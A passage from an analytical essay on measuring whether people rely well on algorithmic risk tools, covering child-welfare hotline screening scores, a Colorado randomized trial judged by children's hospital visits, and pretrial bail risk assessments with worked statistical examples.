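Kawakami and colleagues wanted to teach a skill they call critical use, the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. They present it as a form of appropriate reliance that concerns how a person decides, for work in which the model's target does not capture the worker's goals.

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following the AI's advice when it turns out to be correct and rejecting it when it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also reject this definition, but for a different reason. They argue that it can produce contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers examine the errors in such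 experiments, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is relying too much.

Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, much like the switch fraction. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, interprets it perfectly and picks the person's answer or the AI's, whichever has the better expected payoff. The appropriate reliance level is how often this ideal decision-maker would follow the AI.

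Suppose a trainee and a tool judge the same 100 calls and disagree on 40. They agree on the other 60 and are both right on 50 of them. In 20 of the disagreements, the family has a long record with the county, and the tool is right in 18. In the other 20, there is hardly any record, and the tool is right in only six. Always following the tool would give 74 right answers, and never following it would give 66. The ideal decision-maker would follow it only for families with long records and get 82 right.

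Now suppose the trainee also follows the tool in half of the disagreements, but picks them at random, ten from each group. She follows it exactly as often as she should, yet can expect only 70 right answers. Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole 12-point shortfall to discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases, and none to reliance loss, which comes from following it too often or too seldom overall. Under the usual definition, she would have eight cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, which might suggest that she should trust the tool more. Always following it would gain her four points, compared with 12 for learning to tell the two kinds of family apart.

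This distinction changes the interpretation of some published results. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more.

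All of these quantities require a payoff for each decision, and calculating that payoff requires knowing the right answer. In the example Guo and colleagues use to explain their method, participants earn 50 cents each time they correctly predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. They acknowledge that researchers may assume a payoff that differs from the participants' own, which would make sensible decisions look like mistakes. An agency cannot use their method to determine what the payoff for screening a call should be.

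Critical use does not measure whether a decision is right, since a screener can weigh the caller's account carefully against the score and still be wrong. But if an agency could agree on how to value its decisions, critical use would be one way for screeners to reduce discrimination loss. As long as it cannot, researchers need some other sign that trainees are using their knowledge well, and agreement with experienced workers is the obvious candidate.

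### What workers know that the model does not

One argument for using workers as the standard is that they know more about the call than the model does. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed Allegheny staff and watched them work. They found that workers' reliance on the tool depended partly on what they knew about a case's context, which goes well beyond what the model captures. Cheng and Chouldechova cite the caller's tone and background noises as examples of what a screener can hear but the data never include.

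Workers can also consider aims that the model omits, especially a child's immediate safety. Their decisions can reflect this as well as long-term risk, but the placement record shows only whether a child entered care.

Experienced workers' decisions are also a practical standard. Every call ends in a decision to screen in or screen out, so there is always an answer to compare with the trainee's. Researchers do not have to wait two years for an outcome, or guess what would have happened to a child under the opposite decision. This is a considerable advantage for a training course that has to give feedback within minutes.

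A recorded decision does not always reflect the worker's own judgement. The interviews in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* showed that organizational pressures and incentives influenced how far staff relied on the tool. If a screener recommends an investigation to avoid going against the tool, the database shows the same entry as if she had been worried about the child. The tool may have influenced any decision made since August 2016, so a trainee who agrees with one of those decisions may partly be agreeing with the tool. Older decisions avoid this problem, but the county's practice may have changed since then.

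The most direct evidence on how workers use their extra knowledge comes from Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings there in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 maltreatment reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Those teams discussed each report and reached an initial view before looking at the score.

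The workers often knew things that should affect the decision. They screened out four reports despite the scores because social workers were already in contact with the family or a parent had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. They trusted reports from police officers and health-care workers more than reports from adults in the middle of a divorce. They also considered the current allegations, which the model did not use. When one report said a child had been injured in a fight with their mother, a caseworker said the team would have assigned it for investigation regardless of the family's history.

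But the teams used this knowledge in a rather one-sided way. They accepted scores that supported their view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question one. They tended to dismiss mid-range scores as useless. When a score contradicted them, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, and in both the team had meant to screen the report out.

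Some of their reasons were based on mistaken beliefs about the model. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Explanations are therefore a doubtful test of critical use. The Douglas County teams did compare the score with knowledge the model lacked, but often to defend a conclusion they had already reached. A trainee who cites the case narrative may have based the decision on it, or may have used it to justify a decision already made. Eiermann and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the teams may have been correct to keep their conclusions in most of these cases. The meetings also took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and staff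 may have since changed how they use it.

### Mistakes in the answer key

If experienced workers are the answer key, their mistakes affect the trainee's score. Suppose past workers decide wrongly in a share *e* of calls and the trainee in a share *d*, and their mistakes are unrelated. Since a call has only two possible answers, the trainee agrees with the past decision when both are right or both are wrong:

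measured agreement = (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*) + *ed* = (1 − *e*) − *d*(1 − 2*e*)

If past workers are wrong on 20 percent of calls, a trainee who never makes a mistake scores 80 percent. One who is also wrong on 20 percent scores 68 percent. If training halves her error rate to 10 percent, her score rises to 74 percent, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6.

Random mistakes of this kind make improvements harder to detect. In this example, an experiment comparing trained with untrained novices would need about four and a half times as many decisions to detect the smaller gain just as reliably. But as long as past workers are right more than half the time, random mistakes do not make the better trainee look worse on average. If researchers know the workers' error rate, they can work out the true score from the measured one.

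The result is quite different when the trainee and the past workers tend to make the same mistakes. Let *s* be the share of calls that both get wrong. The general formula is then:

measured agreement = 1 − *e* − *d* + 2*s*

When the mistakes are unrelated, *s* equals *ed* and this becomes the earlier formula. Suppose instead that the trainee and the past workers are each wrong on 20 calls in 100, and that 14 of those calls are the same. She agrees with them on 88 calls. Advice then corrects ten of her mistakes, eight of which the past workers also made, and causes no new ones. Her true accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, while her measured agreement falls from 88 to 82 percent.

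| | True accuracy, before and after | Agreement with past workers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 80% → 90% | 68% → 74% |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 80% → 90% | 88% → 82% |

A trainee scored against experienced workers' decisions gains a point when she corrects a mistake that only she was making, but loses one when she corrects a mistake they make too. Advice that mostly corrects shared mistakes will therefore look harmful by this standard, however useful it is.

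Hotline screeners seem likely to share mistakes because they have similar training and work under the same rules and pressures. If screeners as a group underestimate the long-term risk that the tool predicts, the tool's main benefit would be to correct that mistake. A trainee who learned to imitate experienced workers would learn the mistake too.

These formulas can correct a score only if someone knows which of the workers' decisions were mistakes, but those decisions became the standard because there was no agreed right answer. The formulas are more useful for working out how bad and how widely shared the workers' errors would have to be to overturn a particular result.

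### Which workers to ask

The choice of workers also matters because experienced and newer screeners decide differently. Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019, handled by 11 senior, 16 junior and 49 temporary screeners. The three groups received reports with almost the same average score, about 13, but senior screeners sent more of theirs for investigation at almost every score.

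The published estimates, adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor, imply that senior screeners are more likely than junior screeners to screen a report in. The gap is about ten percentage points at the lowest score, six at a score of 13 and four at the highest score. It narrows because junior screeners follow the score more closely. Each extra point is associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in their chance of screening a report in, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

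If the gap reflects how senior and junior screeners would treat the same calls, they would disagree on at least six in every 100 average-scoring calls. Trainees would then score higher by investigating more families if the benchmark came from senior screeners' decisions, and by following the tool more closely if it came from junior screeners' decisions.

Cheng and Chouldechova say they studied patterns in decisions and not their quality, because they had no good record of which children had been maltreated. Their study therefore can't show that senior screeners are the right standard for trainees, although they may seem the natural choice because they learned the job without the score. Senior screeners might be noticing danger that others miss, or investigating families unnecessarily. Part of the gap may also come from the calls themselves, because supervisors said they sometimes give more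 complex cases to experienced staff. The statistical adjustment covers only what the county recorded about a case, so it misses anything else a supervisor knew.

Experience does not guarantee better use of AI, even on tasks with known right answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored on teaching decisions. The novices trusted the AI's suggestions more and were more accurate overall, although they also accepted more of its wrong suggestions. If the researchers had used the tutors' decisions as the answer key, some of the novices' correct answers would have counted as errors. The result depends on the quality of the AI, and with a worse one the novices could well have done worse than the tutors.

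Researchers could choose the cases on which workers agree instead of choosing one group of workers. In later work, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' consistency with one another to decide when to trust human decisions as labels. If three screeners err independently and each is wrong on 20 percent of calls, they will be unanimous on 52 percent of calls, and their unanimous decisions will be right more than 98 percent of the time. The other 48 percent of calls would need a different standard, and they probably include many of the hard cases in which a trainee most needs guidance.

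Consistency between screeners does not reveal mistakes they share. If all three screeners underestimate the same kind of risk, they will agree on the wrong decision, and the test will count that decision as trustworthy. Consistency is also difficult to measure on a working hotline, because normally one screener takes each call and one supervisor signs it off. Researchers would have to infer from similar calls whether other workers would have agreed, and two calls that look the same in the database may have sounded quite different.

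## Child-protection teams judged by children's hospital admissions

Hospital records might reveal the mistakes that screeners share, because the records come from outside the agency. A doctor who sets a child's broken arm usually doesn't know that hotline staff once closed a report about the family. Researchers can use such records to check a risk score or the decisions of workers who have seen it.

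### A valid score and a better decision

In 2020 a team that included Rhema Vaithianathan and Diana Benavides-Prado of Auckland University of Technology compared the Allegheny score with hospital records for 47,305 children whom callers had reported between April 2010 and May 2016. The 5 percent with the highest scores had 14.5 injury visits per 100 children, against 4.9 per 100 in the lower-scoring half. For injuries from abuse the rates were 2.0 and 0.2, and for self-harm 1.0 and 0.1. As a check, the researchers looked at visits for cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and found no relationship with the score.

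This is good evidence that the score reflects danger to children and not just the agency's habits in removing them. AUT's announcement, *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, went further, saying the research "confirms the value" of such tools in supporting decisions. But all the child-protection reports studied predate the tool, so no screener had seen a score for any of them.

A valid score, even one that predicts injuries perfectly, improves decisions only if it gives workers new information and they change some decisions because of it. Those changes must also be mostly for the better, and an investigation must do the child some good.

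### A trial with families assigned at random

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomized trial that followed an algorithmic tool's effects from social workers' decisions to children's hospital admissions. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, using a tool that Vaithianathan and colleagues had developed, similar to Allegheny's. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports. They heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the family's history and discussed the report until they agreed unanimously on whether to screen it in.

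When a family was first reported, the software randomly assigned it to one of two groups, and the family stayed in that group if it was reported again. The software displayed a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years for one group, and no score for the other. The study therefore compares decisions made with the score to decisions the same pool of workers made without it. The main analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

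The screen most prominently displayed the highest score in the family and also showed what each score meant. A child with a score of 15 had a 14 percent chance of removal, and one with a score of 20 had a 48 percent chance. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and used no information about the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote one down in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Grimon and Mills compare all the families in one group with all those in the other, whether or not the team looked at the score. They therefore estimate the effect of offering the score, which is probably somewhat smaller than the effect of reading it.

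### The harm index

The reference standard came from hospital and emergency-room records for the whole state. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit for each child, starting 30 days after the child's first report in the trial. They left out the first month because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor with an old injury. They then combined the counts:

- standardized count = (child's visits of one kind − average without the score) ÷ standard deviation without the score
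- harm index = average of the six standardized counts, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among children without the score

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare kinds of visit as much influence as common ones, so one extra visit for confirmed maltreatment raises a child's index far more than one extra urgent visit. A single visit can also count more than once, for example as both an urgent visit and an injury visit.

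| Kind of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

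The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20. By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the others. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six changes, including the 21 percent fall in injuries, is statistically significant at the 5 percent level on its own.

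The share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, so families do not seem to have simply avoided hospitals. The software failed to show a score in 11 percent of the cases assigned to have one, and the children in those cases did no better than the comparison group.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Grimon and Mills registered the kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results, although a simple count of distinct visits fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.10. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a 29 percent fall in injuries, as did an intermediate version with the same 4,681 children, so the estimate evidently depends on how the researchers prepared or analysed the data.

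The average also depends heavily on a small number of children. The share of children in the worst one percent of the harm index fell from 1.5 percent without the score to about 0.6 percent with it. This is the most statistically secure result in the trial, though Grimon and Mills had not planned the test. The worst one percent is only about 47 children, with indexes between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If 0.9 percent of a group moved to the mean from even the bottom of that range, the group's average would fall by 0.023 standard deviations, almost half of the whole effect.

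### Better outcomes without more agreement

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children for investigation whether or not they could see the score. The screen-in rate was also roughly the same at every score in both groups, so seeing the score did not shift investigations towards high-scoring children.

If an evaluator had treated the highest-scoring 30 percent of children as the tool's recommendations and counted how often teams followed them, agreement would have been about the same with and without the score. The evaluator would probably have concluded that the teams ignored the tool. Foster-care records would not have revealed the benefit either. During the trial, 3.5 percent of children entered care without the score, and the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher with it, a difference well within chance. The share of children reported again was 61.2 percent without the score and 1.8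 points lower with it, also within chance. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, so this is not evidence that removals stayed the same. But anyone who judged the trial by these two outcomes, which the first version of Allegheny's tool predicted, would have detected no gain.

Grimon and Mills looked for the improvement among the children whom the teams screened out without an investigation. The software assigned families at random, so those whose teams saw a score and those whose teams did not should have started with the same risk. Yet the screened-out children later had a harm index 0.06 lower when the teams had seen a score (p < 0.1). Investigators had not visited these children after the first report, so a visit cannot explain the difference. The teams apparently got better at recognizing which children they could safely leave alone.

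The visits to the other children support the same conclusion. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found an earlier injury on 6 percent of screened-in children when teams had no score and on about 11 percent when teams had one.

When a score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words that distinguished new concerns from old ones. Almost all of the fall in harm came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. That would explain why decisions improved without teams following the score, although word counts from meeting notes are weak evidence of what people were thinking.

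*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Decisions in Northampton moved towards the score, so a flat response like the one in Colorado is not a general feature of good advice.

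### Risk and benefit

A score for foster-care risk describes how likely something is to go wrong. An agency with a limited number of investigators also needs to know how much a visit would help, which depends on both of the child's potential outcomes:

- level of risk = chance of harm without an investigation
- benefit of investigating = chance of harm without an investigation − chance of harm with one

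Suppose a team can investigate only one of two children's cases. Anna scores 19 because her family has a long history with the agency, but a caseworker already visits every week. Ben scores 6, but the caller is worried about a man who has just moved in with Ben's mother.

| | Chance of serious injury if screened out | Chance if investigated | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (score 19) | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
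| Ben (score 6) | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

Across 100 such pairs, investigating every Anna would leave 58 children injured (38 Annas and 20 Bens), while investigating every Ben would leave 48 (40 Annas and eight Bens). Ben, the lower-risk child, is the better choice to investigate, but a benchmark based on the model's target would count choosing him as a mistake.

A careless outcome-based benchmark would make the same error. If it required a visit for every child who would be injured without one, it would favour visiting Anna, who is twice as likely to be injured. The Colorado trial avoids this by comparing average harm in two groups that differ only in whether the teams could see the score, rather than marking individual decisions as right or wrong. A team therefore gets credit only for preventing harm, not for visiting a child it could not help.

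The trial's figures imply that investigations became more useful. Teams investigated 30 percent of children in each group. If investigations were the only way the agency affected harm, each would have to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before (0.05 ÷ 0.30) to produce an average fall of 0.05 standard deviations across all children. This is more than a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not, which seems a lot to gain from choosing different families. The true effect may be smaller than the estimate, or other services may have contributed.

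It is less clear whether the teams considered how much a child would benefit from a visit. Grimon and Mills think this is a likely explanation, noting that the agency had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. But they test the teams' choices by measuring how much harm children had suffered or went on to suffer, which is closer to risk than to benefit. The teams may simply have found children in danger whom the score had missed, and those children may also have had more to gain from a visit.

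High-scoring children can benefit from investigation too. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the threshold at which a report is investigated by default. Those just above it had fewer injuries over the next two months, which the researchers attribute to the investigations rather than to removals from home. The finding applies to children near the threshold, but it supports the assumption that an investigation can prevent injuries.

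### Comparing the teams with the tool alone

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions. State law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the family's history and forbids one for others, so such a group would have been illegal as well as impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated in two ways what would have happened if the score had been given more weight.

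The first method estimates what harm would have come to the children whose teams decided without a score if the agency had instead investigated the 30 percent with the highest scores. Each child's estimate depends on what the team decided and what the tool would have decided.

| | Tool would screen in | Tool would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team screened in | Recorded harm | Recorded harm, assuming that the child would have done just as well without a visit |
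| Team screened out | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit | Recorded harm |

The assumption in the top right cell deliberately favours the tool, because it never counts skipping a useful visit as an error. For the bottom left cell, Grimon and Mills tried a range of possible benefits. Even so, the assisted teams did better than the tool alone as long as an investigation lowered a child's harm index by less than one standard deviation. With larger benefits, the two were about equal. The difference was never clear enough to rule out chance, so the evidence that the teams beat the tool is weaker than the evidence that the tool alone would not have done much better than the teams.

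The method also requires assuming that every investigation brings the same benefit, up to the point where the child has no hospital visits left to prevent. This ignores the difference between Anna and Ben. About 59 percent of the children in the comparison group had no hospital visits, so their harm index could not have improved, however much an investigation might have helped them.

The second method concerns a smaller change, requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children they had screened out. Screened-out children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 above average when teams worked without the tool, but only about 0.1 above average when teams had it (p = 0.07 for the difference). The requirement might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but teams with it had left much less harm to prevent. This method needs fewer assumptions because an investigation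 could not have prevented more measured harm than the child suffered without one. However, it relies on few children and covers only harm that brings a child to hospital.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) judged workers by whether children were later removed to foster care, and reached a very different conclusion about the tool alone. It examined about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. The score predicted removals within two years better than the staff's screening decisions did, and the paper concluded that a policy based on the score would have performed better on average than the workers.

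This is convincing as a claim about predicting removals. An investigation makes removal more likely, which should have made the workers' decisions look like better predictions than they were. But it has the same weakness as the Allegheny accuracy scores when used to judge decision quality, because the workers were not trying to predict removals. Haim and Vaithianathan themselves note that the tool has no information about the current allegation and that the law requires the decision to be based on that allegation.

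They also tried to measure how access to the score changed decisions. For technical reasons, the software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access made teams somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk children, and that the effects faded over time. To isolate the tool's effect, they needed to know how morning and afternoon decisions compared before it arrived, but the earlier records had no reliable times. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average scores were the same. A gap that large could easily hide or imitate a modest effect of the score. The study also has no independent measure of whether children were safer.

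### What hospital records miss

Most maltreatment never produces a hospital record. *Medical treatment following victimization in a national sample of children and youth* (2022) combined two American surveys of 8,503 children and young people. Of these, 5,187 had been exposed to violence at some time, but only 3.4 percent of the full sample had ever seen a doctor or gone to a hospital because of it. The surveys covered more than violence by parents, so they are only a rough guide to maltreatment. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70 percent of the infants had no recorded injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment.

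In the Colorado trial, 77 percent of the reports alleged neglect, which the harm index detects only in part. It can detect neglect when a child has an avoidable asthma attack or swallows a parent's drugs, but it misses a child who is often hungry or alone and never needs urgent treatment. If the score led teams to investigate more injuries and fewer cases of this less visible neglect, the index could improve while some children became worse off.

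Hospitals also record many injuries that maltreatment did not cause. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, studied 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals for fractures or for head or neck injuries, and found that only 3.2 percent had a code related to maltreatment. Doctors miss some cases, but most of the other injuries were presumably accidents. In a randomized trial, accidents should be about equally common in both groups, so they make a real effect harder to detect but should not make an effect appear where there is none.

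Counting only visits for confirmed maltreatment would exclude accidents, but there were only about 25 such visits among the roughly 2,100 children in the comparison group, an average of 0.012 per child. The trial had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, even at a lenient 10 percent significance threshold. Follow-up was also short for families who joined late, because the hospital records ended in June 2022, three months after the last families joined. The trial found no effect among the quarter of children who joined last.

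### Disparities among small groups

Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food assistance than for other children. The estimates suggest that access to the score shrank these gaps by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result from a joint test, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command.

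The researchers also calculated the probability of different changes in the gaps, assuming that any change from a 200 percent reduction to a 200 percent increase was equally plausible before the trial. They conclude that the gaps by ethnicity, gender and income are unlikely to have worsened. This is a reasonable way to describe the estimates, but it adds no new evidence, and people who already expected small effects should be less convinced.

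The results for Black children are the least certain because the trial included only 170 of them. Without the score, teams screened in Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points and access to the score almost eliminated it, but some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills ran their preregistered analysis, which used the full 1–20 score, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. They found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, but with so few children they could have missed a serious increase.

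Estimating the screening gaps under the tool alone required fewer assumptions, because it used only the children's scores and not their outcomes. If the 30 percent of children with the highest scores had been investigated, more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than under the unassisted teams.

Race may affect the hospital records as well. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a December 2024 study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi in which clinicians were more likely to flag Black children's injuries as abuse. A racial gap in confirmed maltreatment could partly reflect how doctors label the same injury in different children. Injury counts are less affected, since a broken arm is recorded whether or not the doctor suspects abuse.

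## Bail decisions judged by what released defendants did

The Colorado trial could compare hospital visits for all the children because a hospital treats a child's broken arm whether or not an agency has investigated her family. Court records, by contrast, show whether a defendant released without bail came back for trial, but not what a defendant who had to post bail would have done without it. Anyone who scores individual bail decisions by outcomes therefore lacks that outcome for the defendants the judge considered risky.

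### The hearing and the score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the arrested person can go home while the case is pending. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which releases people on a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which releases them only if they deposit money. No court has yet found the arrested person guilty, so the judge is supposed to avoid jailing them unless the risks of release are high enough. The judge has to consider the risk that the person will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, along with other factors such as ties to the community.

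The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age, charges and criminal history to predict missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for each of the first two and a yes-or-no flag for the third. The scoring rule, which Imai (2025) shows in the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, just adds up points, so the PSA is far simpler than most of what people now call AI. For missed hearings, a pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two. A person with all three has four points and gets a score of 4. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

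In child protection, the tool predicted foster care placement, which differed somewhat from what the screeners cared about. In bail cases, however, the PSA predicts the same events that judges have to consider, so scoring a judge against the model's target is nearly the same as scoring her by later outcomes. Arrests are still only a proxy for crime, but the main difficulty is that many of the outcomes are missing.

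### Selective labels and omitted payoffs

Lenders have the same selective labels problem as courts, because a loan an officer refused has no repayment record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term "selective labels" to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and four colleagues.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the same five researchers, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, studied the problem in New York City's bail decisions. They asked whether a model could choose whom to release better than the judges did. To find out, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although courts assign cases to them more or less at random.

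Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can use the model to pick ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model's choices were better. This comparison can test jailing more defendants but not releasing more, because nobody knows how the ten whom the lenient judge jailed would have behaved. In one of the researchers' simulations, following the model reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people.

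A judge might still have good reasons to depart from such a model, because she may have aims, called omitted payoffs, that the predicted outcome leaves out. She may worry more about violence than about missed hearings, want to avoid racial disparities in jailing, or hesitate to jail a father who would lose his job. If researchers score her only on missed hearings, pursuing these aims will look like poor prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these aims and found that the model could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but researchers can check only the aims for which they have data.

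This comparison set the model alone against unassisted judges. It leaves open whether a judge who sees a model's advice decides any better.

### The four kinds of decision

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a method for comparing decisions made by humans alone, humans with AI, and AI alone. Their reference standard is a potential outcome, meaning what a person would do if released on a signature bond, whichever decision the judge made. They chose it partly because the PSA is designed to predict how people behave after release. If "failing" means being arrested for a new crime, each decision falls into one of four cells.

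| | Judge sets a signature bond | Judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Person would not fail on a signature bond | True negative | False positive (unnecessary bail) |
| Person would fail on a signature bond | False negative | True positive |

The court's records are enough to fill in only the left-hand column. They show whether each person with a signature bond failed, so researchers can count the true and false negatives. For people with cash bail, researchers know the total but not how it divides into true and false positives.

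Many people given cash bail have outcomes on record because some pay and go home. In early data from Dane County, about 23 percent of them were arrested for a new crime. But they were under cash bail at the time, and a person with money at stake, or who has spent some weeks in jail, may behave differently than on a signature bond.

### What random assignment reveals

Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 cases into two equal groups and shows the judge the score in only one group. "Released" here means released on a signature bond.

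| | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and failed (false negatives) | 140 | 137 | −3 |
| Released and did not fail (true negatives) | 560 | 583 | +23 |
| Bail, but would not have failed (false positives) | unknown | unknown | −23 |
| All errors | unknown | unknown | −26 |

The −23 in the fourth row comes from a simple argument. Every person who would not fail on a signature bond is either a true negative or a false positive, depending on the judge's decision. Since the court assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of such people. If 23 more of them are true negatives in the assisted group, 23 fewer must be false positives:

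change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

In 1,000 cases, false negatives fell by three and false positives by 23, so total errors fell by 26, or 2.6 percentage points. The error rates are unknown. If 700 people in each group would not fail, the unassisted judge made 280 errors and the assisted judge 254. If 800 would not fail, they made 380 and 354. The unassisted error rate could be anywhere from 16.3 to 44.0 percent, and the difference is 26 errors throughout that range.

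D'Amour points out that many evaluators already collect the data this needs, which is how many people the decision-makers accept and how many of those turn out badly. In the example, twice the change in false negatives minus the change in releases gives the same answer (2 × −3 − 20 = −26). Two evaluators who saw three fewer failures and 20 more releases might disagree about which mattered more. The formula makes that choice explicit because it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

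Two random groups are never exactly alike, and the calculation is sensitive to the differences between them. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, more than twice the improvement in the example.

### Why the tool alone gets only a range

The tool doesn't make the decisions for any group in this experiment, but researchers can still work out what it would have recommended in every case. Only the cases where it disagrees with the judge matter.

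Suppose the tool disagrees with the unassisted judge in 250 of her 1,000 cases. In 180 of these, she released the defendant and the tool recommends bail. Of those 180 defendants, 60 failed and 120 did not, so the tool would have avoided 60 false negatives but added 120 false positives, a net increase of 60 errors. In the other 70 cases, she set bail and the tool would have released the defendant. The tool would have avoided 70 errors if none of these defendants would have failed, and added 70 if all of them would have. Compared with the judge, the tool alone would therefore have made between 10 fewer and 130 more errors.

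The assisted group can narrow this range. Suppose the tool recommends release for 590 people in each group.

| People for whom the tool recommends release | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not fail | 440 | 462 |
| Released, failed | 80 | 83 |
| Bail, outcome on release unknown | 70 | 45 |

Because the groups are alike, at least 462 of the 590 people in the unassisted group would not have failed. Only 440 such people are recorded, so at least 22 of the 70 people whose outcomes are unknown would not have failed. By the same reasoning, at least three of the 70 would have failed. The tool alone would therefore have made between 53 and 98 more false positives than the judge and between 12 and 57 fewer false negatives. Overall, it would have made anywhere from four fewer errors than the judge to 86 more.

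The tool in this example is certainly harsher than the judge and probably less accurate, but the data cannot confirm that it is less accurate. More cases would reduce the role of chance, but they would not show what the remaining people would have done. Researchers would have to make further assumptions, for instance that people with the same record would behave the same way, but the judge may have set bail because of something not in the record.

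The range is useful only if the judge rarely sets bail for people the tool recommends releasing. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried the method on 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania. Judges had incarcerated 27 percent of them even though a risk model predicted they would not be rearrested, and there was no second group to narrow the range. Every comparison with the judges was inconclusive.

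### How bad each error is

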